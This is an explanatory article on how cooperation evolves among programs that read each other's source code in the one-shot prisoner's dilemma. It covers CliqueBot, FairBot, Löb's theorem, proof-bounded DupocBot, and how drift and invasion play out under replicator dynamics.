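# Evolution of cooperation among programs that read each other's source code in the prisoner's dilemma

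## The game, the programs and how selection acts on them

In a program game, sometimes called an open-source game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program takes the opponent's source code as input and outputs its player's move. Much of the work on these games concerns the prisoner's dilemma, where letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible even between players who meet only once. In an evolutionary version, a population of programs plays the game. Programs that score higher leave more copies, and occasional changes to the code produce new programs. Researchers can then study which programs remain after a long time.

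### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker then added the name and the story about two prisoners. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left.

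| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 2 | S = −1 |
| Player defects | T = 3 | P = 0 |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. With the numbers here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does: 3 instead of 2 if the opponent cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the opponent defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation. But two players who both defect get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

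Repeating the game is the best-known way to make cooperation possible, because players can then respond to each other's past moves. A program game keeps the single round but lets each program read the other's source code before choosing a move.

### Letting programs read each other

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) imagined a tournament of masked players who cannot recognise their opponents, but who each receive the opponent's program as data before moving. Howard took the idea from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode the whole text of a program) written on their foreheads. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that Binmore still thought it irrational to cooperate. Preston McAfee had independently reached Howard's main result in an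 unpublished 1984 paper. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also list Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 treatment as a precursor. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium*.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) distinguishes two games: the one designers play when they choose which programs to submit, and the prisoner's dilemma that the programs then play. To find the result of a match, one runs program A on the source code of B and B on the source code of A, then looks up the two moves in the payoff table.

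The simplest programs ignore their opponent's source code. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, so CooperateBot earns −1 and DefectBot earns 3 when they play each other. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so CooperateBot is exploitable.

A more discriminating program might simulate its opponent and base its move on the result. Howard recognized that if the opponent also simulates, each simulation contains another one and neither program finishes. Howard's rules therefore require an answer within a fixed time or number of steps, and Tennenholtz used a language without loops, in which every program stops. The best-known cooperative programs in this literature don't use simulation. CliqueBot compares its opponent's source code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. FairBot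 cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because they earn 2 each, while a player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 0. Two DefectBots also form one, because no program can earn more than 0 against DefectBot.

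Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing moves, possibly at random, provided each player gets at least the payoff the other could hold them down to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is P, here 0. In one equilibrium, for example, one program always cooperates and gets 0.5, while the other defects half the time and gets 2.5. The player who gets 0.5 can't do better by switching programs, because the opponent's program would then defect.

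The equilibrium concept shows that cooperation is possible, but not whether players would arrive at it. One way to study that question is to model a population under selection. Game theorists hoped that evolution would single out one equilibrium among many, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), this hope has not been fulfilled, partly because there are now several competing definitions of evolutionary stability.

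### Copying in proportion to payoff

Programs can spread by imitation as well as by biological reproduction. For example, each player might occasionally compare payoffs with another player chosen at random and, if the other earned more, adopt that player's program with a probability proportional to the difference. This rule yields replicator dynamics, the standard model of selection, in which a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less.

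Let p be a program's share of a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let W be its fitness, meaning a base level plus its average payoff, and let W̄ be the average fitness of the whole population. The share in the next generation is

p′ = p × W / W̄.

When the changes are small, one can write this as a differential equation, dp/dt = p(W − W̄)/W̄, which is the replicator equation.

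In a population of 90% CooperateBot and 10% DefectBot, CooperateBot earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7 on average, and DefectBot earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. Adding the base level of 1 gives fitnesses of 2.7 and 3.7, with a population average of 2.8. DefectBot's share therefore rises to 0.1 × 3.7 / 2.8, or about 13.2%. DefectBot earns 1 more than CooperateBot at every mixture, so its share keeps rising. After ten generations, CooperateBot's share is below 4%, and the average payoff is falling from its initial 1.8 toward 0.

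Replicator dynamics can change only the shares of programs already in the population. A population made up entirely of CooperateBot would stay that way forever, because it contains no DefectBot to copy. New programs have to come from mutation. The usual analysis starts with a resident, the program that most of the population runs, and adds a mutant, a rare variant.

In the next case, the resident is a conditional cooperator, a program that reads its opponent's source code, cooperates with its own copies and with CooperateBot, and defects against DefectBot. FairBot is one example. The entries below are the payoffs to the program on the left.

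| | against conditional cooperator | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Reading the code fully protects conditional cooperators against a mutant that always defects. If 90% of the population are conditional cooperators and 10% are DefectBot, the conditional cooperators earn 1.8 and DefectBot earns 0. With the same base level as before, DefectBot's share falls from 10% to under 4% in one generation.

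### Stability and drift

John Maynard Smith's test determines whether a resident program r can resist displacement by mutants. Let E(a, b) be what program a earns against program b. The resident is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every possible mutant m, either E(r, r) > E(m, r), or E(r, r) = E(m, r) and E(r, m) > E(m, m). A rare mutant meets residents almost all the time, so whether it spreads normally depends on its payoff against them. Its meetings with other mutants matter only when that payoff equals the resident's. The condition for a Nash equilibrium is weaker, requiring only that no mutant earns more against residents than the resident does.

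Defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but DefectBot is not evolutionarily stable in the program game. A conditional cooperator that appears among DefectBots earns 0 against them, the same as they earn against each other, but two conditional cooperators that meet earn 2 each. Once the mutant has copies to meet, it does better than the residents, and selection increases its share of the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a game with the same structure to show why a Nash equilibrium need not be stable.

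The conditional cooperator also ties with CooperateBot, because all four payoffs in Maynard Smith's test are 2. Selection neither favours nor removes the CooperateBot mutant, so its share changes only by neutral drift, meaning chance differences in who copies whom.

Selection may not remove CooperateBot, even though it is weakly dominated by the conditional cooperator, meaning that it never does better and does worse against DefectBot. Replicator dynamics is guaranteed to remove only programs that do strictly worse than some other program against every opponent, and only if every program was present at the start. As long as DefectBot is absent, CooperateBot does as well as the conditional cooperator.

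Drift alone can let one program's descendants take over a finite population. Suppose that no program in a population of N players earns more than any other. If copying continues long enough, every program will descend from just one of the original N, and each of the N has the same chance of being that ancestor. A mutant's fixation probability is the chance that its descendants take over the whole population. For a neutral mutant, it is therefore 1/N, or 1% with 100 players.

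*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) calls a resident evolutionarily robust against a mutant if the mutant's chance of replacing it is at most this figure, 1/N. The conditional cooperator only just meets this condition against CooperateBot, whose chance is exactly 1/N, and it can still be replaced. If each act of copying has a probability u of producing CooperateBot by mistake, about N × u such mutants appear per generation, each with a 1/N chance of taking over. Successful takeovers therefore begin at a rate of about u per generation whatever the size of the population, although each takes longer to complete in a large one.

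### Invasion in two steps

Drift towards CooperateBot doesn't change payoffs while everyone cooperates and earns 2, but it can let DefectBot spread if it appears later. Let x be CooperateBot's share when DefectBot appears, with conditional cooperators making up nearly all the rest. A rare DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from everyone else, so it averages 3x, while the others still earn about 2. DefectBot therefore spreads if 3x > 2, which happens when CooperateBot makes up more than two-thirds of the population. For other payoffs, the threshold is (R − P)/(T − P).

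This is an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant spreads by drift and a second mutant, which the original residents would have beaten, then benefits from its presence. The second mutant can invade before the first reaches fixation. In a population of 100, a single CooperateBot has roughly a 1 in 67 chance of reaching 67 copies before it dies out, if only drift affects its numbers.

Early DefectBot mutants may well interrupt the spread of CooperateBot. A CooperateBot loses 1 whenever it meets DefectBot, and a conditional cooperator loses nothing, so selection works against CooperateBot for as long as DefectBot survives. Whether the population becomes open to exploitation therefore depends partly on how often such mutants appear. If they are frequent, conditional cooperators stay common, but a long period without them lets CooperateBot accumulate. If some conditional cooperators remain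 when DefectBot begins to spread, they can increase again once few CooperateBots are left to exploit.

Maynard Smith's test does not fully cover such sequences, because it pits the resident against one kind of mutant at a time. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) gives an example of what this can miss. Players choose between two moves and lose 1 if they choose the same one. A resident that picks each move half the time is stable against a mutant that favours one move three to one, and against a mutant with the opposite bias. If both mutants arrive in equal numbers, their biases cancel and everyone earns the same, so the resident loses its advantage. For strategies that depend only on past moves, *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) cites a stronger result by Boyd and Lorberbaum that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable once mutants can be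 of different kinds.

A program that reacts only to behaviour cannot penalise a mutant that behaves identically towards it, which is a general difficulty for cooperative programs. Barasz and colleagues proved a precise version of this for programs they call modal agents, which decide solely by what they can prove about how an opponent moves against them and against a few simpler programs such as DefectBot. If two opponents provably make the same moves against every program, a modal agent treats them alike, however differently they are written.

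Checking an opponent's behavior instead of its text mostly helps designers, since a stray space or a change of programming language no longer prevents cooperation. But a resident that does this always has neutral mutants. Reworded copies of the resident are harmless, but mutants that pass all its checks and are more generous in some other respect are dangerous. A resident can catch CooperateBot by also checking how the opponent would treat DefectBot, but it will still miss a mutant that is generous only to some program outside its checks. CliqueBot avoids this problem by comparing texts, but it therefore defects against harmless rewordings of itself. Few cooperative programs are strictly stable for this reason, so the practical question is usually which neutral mutants can enter a given resident's population and which other programs those mutants then allow in.

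### What the model idealises

In the basic model, each program runs exactly the code that its opponent reads. Howard compared this with the "green-beard effect" in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and also makes them altruistic towards others with the label. Mutants that keep the label but lose the altruism can undermine this cooperation. In the program game the label is the gene itself, so a program cannot fake it. Howard doubted that direct recognition of genetic code ever occurs in nature. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their set-up. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, relax the related assumption that each program can read all of the other's code. In their experiments, replicator dynamics selected for more cooperation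 when programs could read more of each other's code.

The basic model also deducts nothing from a program's payoff for reading its opponent's code, even though the proofs that some programs search for might take intractably long to find. The tie between the conditional cooperator and CooperateBot depends on this assumption. If reading reduced a program's payoff even slightly, CooperateBot would score higher than the resident conditional cooperator in a population where everyone cooperates, and it would spread by selection instead of by luck.

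## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves

Game theorists have described CliqueBot several times under different names. Howard called it MIRROR, and Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, called it the self-recognition player. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, calls it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the "clique" of programs identical to it.

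### How a program can check for its own text

A program can easily compare its text with its opponent's if the computer running the match makes both available as files. Tennenholtz assumed this, so his version needs little more than one instruction: cooperate if file P1 equals file P2, and otherwise defect.

Howard's players receive only the opponent's program, so CliqueBot must contain a record of its own text. A complete copy of the program inside itself would have to contain another copy, and so on without end, so Howard wrote the program in two halves. The first half is a set of instructions, and the second half repeats them in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks, which is true only of an identical program.

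Howard also wrote this as a working program in BASIC. It has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines of data that repeat them, and a final line marking the end. The program compares its stored data first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data. Programmers call this technique quining. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in mathematical logic, guarantees that such self-referring programs exist in any general-purpose programming language.

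Howard counted a program's memory as part of its code. A CliqueBot that stored records of earlier games would therefore stop matching its copies, unless the comparison excluded those records.

### Why no mutant can enter

Let c be the resident CliqueBot and m any program with a different text. Because c defects against m, m earns P if it defects and S if it cooperates. Therefore

E(c, c) = R > P ≥ E(m, c).

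A population of CliqueBots meets the first condition of Maynard Smith's test against every possible mutant, so the second condition is not needed. With the payoffs used here, residents earn 2 from each other, while DefectBot, FairBot and a reworded CliqueBot each earn 0 from them and CooperateBot earns −1. No mutant is neutral, so none can spread by neutral drift and make it possible for a second mutant to invade.

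The result also holds when many kinds of mutant arrive together. If mutants make up a share e of the population, a resident earns at least (1 − e)R + eP, because it never cooperates with a defector. A mutant earns at most (1 − e)P + eT, and only if every other mutant cooperates when it defects. With these payoffs, residents do better whenever 2(1 − e) > 3e, so any mixture of mutants making up less than 40% of the population shrinks.

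In a finite population, a mutant could still reach fixation by chance, but this is very unlikely. Suppose that at each step one program, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, leaves a copy that replaces a program chosen at random. In a population of 100 with a base fitness of 1, a single reworded CliqueBot has less than one chance in a trillion of taking over, compared with 1 in 100 for a neutral mutant.

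### How a clique starts among defectors

DefectBot is much easier to displace. If CliqueBots make up a share q of a population that otherwise consists of DefectBots, each CliqueBot earns

qR + (1 − q)P,

while each DefectBot earns P. The difference is q(R − P), or 2q here, which is positive however small q is. The clique therefore has no threshold to pass. Howard gave an example with five programs of each kind, using payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When every program plays every other once, a defector collects 9 points and a MIRROR program 13.

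The advantage is small at first, though. A lone CliqueBot has no copy to meet, so it needs luck to reproduce the first time. Under the replicator rule with a base fitness of 1, a clique takes about 50 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 10%, and then about seven more to pass 50%.

Copying errors also create a small threshold that the clique's share of the population, q, must exceed for the clique to grow. Suppose that a fraction u of CliqueBot's copies contain errors and that these altered programs earn 0 from everyone. The clique then grows only if (1 − u)(1 + 2q) > 1 + 2q². With an error rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.5%. If errors affect more than about 27% of copies, the clique shrinks whatever its share.

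### Harmless errors and rival cliques

An established clique can persist despite a modest rate of copying errors. When copying introduces errors 1% of the time, altered programs make up about 1.5% of the population at any time, and the average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.94. This loss is entirely unnecessary when the altered programs would also have cooperated.

The effect of a copying error depends on how the program recognises itself. In Tennenholtz's version, one stray space creates a new clique immediately, because two copies of the altered file still match each other. In Howard's version, an extra space among the instructions leaves the stored record unchanged. The altered program therefore defects against its own copies and cooperates with the original CliqueBots, which defect against it, so it earns −1 against them. An error in the stored record alone makes the program recognise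 neither the originals nor itself, so it behaves like DefectBot. A new clique in Howard's version needs matching changes to the instructions and the stored record, which Howard pointed out a programmer could easily make.

Two cliques defect against each other even if their programs differ by only one character. If clique A makes up a share q of the population and clique B makes up the rest, A's members each earn 2q and B's members each earn 2(1 − q). With a 60–40 split, for example, they earn 1.2 and 0.8. The larger clique therefore grows until the smaller one disappears. At an even split everyone earns 1, half of what they would earn if the cliques cooperated with each other.

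The same calculation applies to a clique facing FairBots. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's text is different, and FairBot defects because it can't find a proof that CliqueBot will cooperate. Each program earns 2 from its own group and 0 from the other. But FairBots can assemble a majority more easily because they cooperate with each other even when written in different programming languages, as Barasz and colleagues showed. CliqueBots don't, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one written in C++ and another in Python.

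The two earliest versions of CliqueBot have this problem. LaVictoire and colleagues note that Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee specified his as a formula in recursion theory. The two programs would have defected against each other. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". Selection would eventually eliminate all but one clique, and which one survived would depend on their initial numbers, since none is better than the others.

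### The secret handshake

Biologists and economists have studied a similar way for cooperators to find each other without reading code. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Robson introduced a "secret handshake" mutant that sends a costless signal, cooperates with opponents that send the same signal, and defects against all others. It spreads among DefectBots just as CliqueBot does.

The difference appears when the population includes a faker, a mutant that sends the signal but always defects. The entries below are the payoffs to the strategy on the left.

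| | against DefectBot | against handshaker | against faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handshaker | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Faker | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A faker earns more than a handshaker in any population that contains either type, so the population returns to defection. Robson concluded that handshaking mutants can bring about cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma only temporarily. In a game where the better outcome is itself evolutionarily stable, the handshake can move the population to that outcome permanently, because a faker would gain nothing by deviating.

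After the fakers take over, a new mutant with a different signal can start the process again. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied this cycle using signals that reduce the sender's payoff. As the mutation probability approaches zero, cooperation occurs half the time on average. In their simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods. Cooperation was generally more common when the payoff for mutual cooperation was much higher than for mutual defection and only slightly lower than for exploiting a cooperator. In some cases, though, a higher payoff for exploitation led to more cooperation.

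CliqueBot's signal is its source code, as is the label in Howard's green-beard comparison. No mutant can fake this signal, because a mutant that copies the whole text also cooperates, and one that changes the instruction to cooperate no longer matches. If a program could display one text and run another, CliqueBot would be as vulnerable as any other program that relies on a handshake.

### Imitation with perfect and imperfect recognition

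Where a population spends most of its time over many rare mutations, whatever program it starts with, depends on how easily it moves from each program to the others. Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, compared these moves for players who follow rules of thumb and can recognise, perhaps imperfectly, the rules that others follow. A player might learn an opponent's rule by watching other interactions, or from visible signs such as blushing after a lie.

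In each period of Levine and Pesendorfer's model, one player chosen at random may change strategy. Usually this player adopts the strategy that earns the most among those already in use. With a small probability, proportional to a number ε, the player copies someone at random regardless of success. With a much smaller probability, εⁿ, the player picks from all possible strategies, including ones that nobody uses. Levine and Pesendorfer call this innovation, and assume that n exceeds the number of players. For small ε, every player copying someone at random is then more likely than one player innovating.

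They proved that, as ε approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time with everyone using a single strategy. One can identify it by comparing strategies in pairs. A strategy qualifies if it earns more than each possible rival whenever the two share the population and it has at least half. To replace such a strategy, a rival needs one innovation and then enough random copying to reach at least half the population, while the strategy can displace the rival with less random copying. Each random copy multiplies the probability by another factor of ε, so as ε shrinks, moves toward the strategy become far more frequent than moves away from it.

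If players can always recognise whether an opponent uses their own strategy, the strategy that survives takes the action that is best for both when it meets a copy of itself. Against anyone else, it takes the action that maximises the difference between its own payoff and the opponent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperating with copies and defecting against everyone else, as CliqueBot does. When CliqueBot and DefectBot each make up half the population, CliqueBot earns 1 on average and DefectBot earns 0. In an equal mix with CooperateBot, CliqueBot earns 2.5 and CooperateBot earns 0.5.

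Two versions of CliqueBot do equally well when each has half the population, so neither has an advantage in the model. Levine and Pesendorfer therefore expect everyone to use the same version most of the time, with occasional shifts to another. During a shift, players using different versions briefly punish each other. A shift requires half the population to change version by random copying, so shifts would be extremely rare in a large population.

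The pairwise test doesn't cover populations with three or more different programs, where CliqueBot can lose. For example, if half the population were a program that cooperates with DefectBot but defects against CliqueBot, and nearly all the rest were CliqueBot, a rare DefectBot would earn 1.5 and CliqueBot would earn 1. This is possible because the mutants exceed the 40% limit derived earlier. Levine and Pesendorfer argue that such helper programs don't affect the long-run result, because they earn too little to survive until the program they help appears.

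When recognition is imperfect, each player receives a signal that is only more or less likely if the opponent uses the same strategy. Let s be the probability of a particular signal when the strategies are the same, and d its probability when they differ. For games in which cooperating costs one player an amount and gives the other a benefit, the surviving strategy cooperates after that signal if

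(s − d) × benefit > (s + d) × cost.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperation costs 1 and gives the opponent 3, so the condition becomes s > 2d. With two equally accurate signals, "same" and "different", cooperation survives only if they are right more than two-thirds of the time. At 90% accuracy, players cooperate 90% of the time and earn 1.8 on average. At 60% accuracy, nobody cooperates and everyone earns 0.

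The formula treats each opponent as if half the population used a different strategy, even though in the long run almost everyone uses the same one. Players therefore punish members of their own group whenever the signal is wrong. Levine and Pesendorfer also considered a game with a hostile action that lowers both players' payoffs. For some levels of signal accuracy and of the hostile player's own loss, players withhold cooperation after a "same" signal and take the hostile action after a "different" signal, which leaves them worse off than if they had all defected.

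They also added a strategy that looks the same as any other and learns nothing about its opponents. This strategy wipes out cooperation in the long run, much as fakers do in the handshake model. The abstract of the published article, *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (2007), reports that, in general, more accurate information leads to better long-run outcomes and full efficiency requires perfect recognition. A program game with fully readable code provides that recognition, at least for exact copies.

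### Cliques that accept equivalent code

CliqueBot would avoid much of its wasteful defection if it also cooperated with programs that do the same thing but have different source code. It could use a list of acceptable programs, but LaVictoire and colleagues object that the programmers would still have to anticipate one another's work. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses to play the prisoner's dilemma, so that the programs could differ in everything else.

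The most inclusive clique would accept every program that gives the same output as its own members against every possible opponent. Nakayama points out that such a clique is impossible because, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether that program behaves identically to a given one.

Nakayama instead defined a family of equivalent programs that an algorithm can recognise. Such a family can be built, for example, by adding instructions that have no effect to an ancestor program. With two such instructions to choose from, there are 2ⁿ ways to add n of them. Two programs are kin if they have a common ancestor under the chosen rule. Each program cooperates with its kin and defects against all other programs. The family can be infinitely large, and the recursion theorem again guarantees that there are programs that can recognise it.

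A wider clique keeps most of CliqueBot's protection. Every member defects against outsiders, so an outsider still earns at most P from them, while members earn R from each other. Nakayama proved that such a family is collectively stable, meaning that selection removes outsiders but not other members. Harmless errors of the accepted kinds no longer prevent cooperation, and different versions can combine their numbers. For example, two separate cliques with 30% of the population each would lose to a third with 40%, but they would win if they recognised each other.

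Drift returns within the family because its members all earn the same payoff. This does no harm if they really are equivalent, because even as their source code changes, they still make the same moves against every opponent, including later mutants. But a clique with a looser test, which accepted any program that cooperated with its members, would admit CooperateBot. DefectBot could then invade indirectly, as it can in FairBot populations.

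Howard's subroutine test has another possible weakness. A mutant might pass the test by keeping the approved subroutine somewhere in its code, but ignore the subroutine's result and defect. The test is safe only if it shows that the opponent uses the subroutine to choose its move, which is harder than finding a matching piece of text.

Even a sound test rejects some equivalent programs. Nakayama proved that every family of kin recognisers has an outsider that behaves exactly as its members do. The outsider cooperates with the family, but the family's members defect against it. It also defects against its own copies, so selection removes it. Separate families also defect against each other. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that identifies all kin recognisers, so programs in different families cannot avoid this by accepting every kin recogniser.

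## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the opponent will

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Because it doesn't compare texts, it can cooperate with programs written differently, which cliques based on matching text rarely do. But CooperateBot, which always cooperates, can spread through a population of FairBots by neutral drift, and DefectBot, which always defects, can then invade. How often this happens and how long defection then lasts depend mostly on which mutations are common.

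### What FairBot looks for

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot as a program that cooperates with an opponent X if Peano arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can also prove facts about programs, because one can encode a program's text as a number and each step of its run as a calculation. FairBot can refer to itself for the same reason that CliqueBot can contain a record of its own text.

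The idealised FairBot has no limit on the length of its proofs. No real program could finish checking infinitely many proofs, so Barasz and colleagues treat this FairBot as a formula of arithmetic, which is either true or false for each opponent.

The proof that CooperateBot cooperates is very short, so FairBot cooperates with it. No proof shows that DefectBot cooperates, because it doesn't, so FairBot defects.

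No opponent can exploit FairBot, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. If FairBot cooperates with X, there is a proof that X cooperates with FairBot, so X does cooperate. FairBot therefore never gets the sucker's payoff of −1. It can get 3 when its opponent cooperates but Peano arithmetic does not prove that the opponent will.

### How Löb's theorem makes two FairBots cooperate

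When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they always cooperate, using a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

The notation □A means "Peano arithmetic proves A". Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □A → A, then it also proves A. Peano arithmetic therefore proves □A → A only for statements A that it can already prove. This is surprising because □A → A means only that if A is provable, then A is true, and a sound system might be expected to prove that for every statement.

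Now let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues give the argument in these steps:

1. By the definition of FairBot, a proof of A makes the second FairBot cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first one cooperate. So □A → B and □B → A.
2. If both A and B have proofs, then both are true.
3. Any proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
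4. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can itself carry out the reasoning up to this point, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Since the proof exists, both FairBots cooperate. They don't need to have the same source code, or even use the same axioms, as long as both sets of axioms can prove everything in some shared system that is strong enough for the five steps.

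Löb's theorem depends on a self-referring sentence, and Critch and colleagues explain the theorem in terms of the programs. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Suppose that Ψ has a proof. One can check that proof mechanically, so there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and such a proof makes them cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This reasoning therefore proves Ψ, so both programs cooperate.

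A similar argument for mutual defection fails because FairBot defects only when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that it contains no such proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that any proof is absent would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

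Critch and colleagues showed that the result reverses for a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two such programs defect against each other if they can search long enough, because a proof leads them to defect rather than cooperate. The program looks more generous than FairBot but does worse against copies of itself.

### DupocBot and the limit on proof length

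DupocBot is a version of FairBot that could actually run. It goes through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with DupocBot. It cooperates as soon as it finds one, and defects if it finds none. It is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

Whether two DupocBots cooperate is harder to establish, because the proof must now fit within the limit. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate whenever k is large enough. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. The self-referring sentence avoids the endless regress that many people imagine, in which each program must prove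 that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on.

If the proof-length limit k is too small, DupocBot defects even against its own copies. With a limit of ten characters, it couldn't write down a proof that CooperateBot cooperates. A mutation that lowers the limit this far would produce a program that behaves like DefectBot, and selection would remove it from a population of working DupocBots. Once the limit is large enough, its exact value doesn't affect payoffs unless searching for proofs reduces them.

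DupocBot also defects against cooperative programs whose code is too complex for it to analyse. An unconditional cooperator with such code earns −1 from each DupocBot, so it isn't a neutral mutant. Only unconditional cooperators whose cooperation is easy to prove can spread by drift.

Critch and colleagues suggest that DupocBots could strongly affect how a population evolves, because they reward opponents whose cooperation they can verify. They leave open which conditions would lead a population containing DupocBots to evolve until every program rewards verifiable cooperation. In the calculations below, DupocBot with a large enough limit has the same payoffs as FairBot.

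### The 2013 argument that FairBots give way to defectors

In 2013, a commenter on the forum LessWrong raised the problem of drift under the post that announced the paper by Barasz and colleagues. The commenter argued that CliqueBots immediately punish any mutant, whereas a population of FairBots accumulates mutations until exploitable programs such as CooperateBot appear. Once these are common enough, DefectBots appear and spread, even though the remaining FairBots punish them. The commenter concluded that the process ends in "the stable but suboptimal equilibrium of DefectBots", or of other programs that defect against each other.

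The commenter added in a footnote that the probability of this outcome depends on the details of the random process. Under mild assumptions, such as a maximum program size, they expected defection unless the population happened to reach a clique first.

The commenter called an equilibrium stable if, when one player switches to another program with a very small probability, the other player still has no better program to submit and the player who switched does strictly worse. Two CliqueBots are stable in this sense, but two FairBots are not, because a player can switch from FairBot to CooperateBot without doing worse.

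But the proposed endpoint, two DefectBots, is also unstable by the commenter's definition, for the same reason that DefectBot is not evolutionarily stable. A player who occasionally submits FairBot instead loses nothing, and the other player would then do better by submitting FairBot too.

The same is true of the "other" mutually defecting programs. Suppose every resident defects against its own kind and so earns P. FairBot never earns less than P. If the residents defect against FairBot, it earns P from them, as they do from each other, and R from its own copies. If they cooperate with FairBot, it earns at least R from them. Either way, selection favours FairBot once it has a few copies. The comment is right that FairBot populations can break down, but showing that the breakdown is permanent would require a separate argument.

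### How far drift has to go

Another reader in the same discussion suggested treating such a population as a system of equations that tracks each program's share over time, starting with CooperateBot, DefectBot and possibly FairBot. Three programs are enough to test the drift argument. Let f, c and d be the shares of FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Their average payoffs are:

- FairBot: 2f + 2c
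- CooperateBot: 2f + 2c − d
- DefectBot: 3c

As calculated earlier, a rare DefectBot can spread only if CooperateBot's share of the population exceeds (R − P)/(T − P), which is 2/3 here. This threshold falls as T, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, rises. If T were 10 instead of 3, DefectBot could invade once CooperateBot made up more than 20% of the population. If T were only slightly above 2, DefectBot could invade only after CooperateBot had replaced nearly every FairBot.

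### Why the collapse reverses in a large population

Suppose that drift has carried CooperateBot past two-thirds and DefectBot has begun to spread. FairBot earns d more than CooperateBot, so FairBot gains on CooperateBot for as long as any defectors remain. FairBot also earns more than DefectBot when

f(R − P) > c(T − R),

which here means 2f > c. DefectBot does well only while there are more than two CooperateBots for every FairBot. Its own spread lowers that ratio, because CooperateBot is the only program that loses anything to it.

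With these payoffs, FairBot's share doesn't fall even during the collapse. The difference between its payoff and the population average works out as

(2f + 2c) − average payoff = 2fd,

which is never negative. So under replicator dynamics, FairBot's share rises whenever DefectBot is present and stays constant otherwise. All the ground that DefectBot gains comes from CooperateBot.

This depends partly on the payoffs. In general, the difference is d × [f(R − P) − c(T + S − R − P)]. The second term is zero here because T + S = R + P. If T were larger, FairBot's share could fall for a while when CooperateBots were very common. But it would still rise relative to CooperateBot's share throughout, and would eventually recover.

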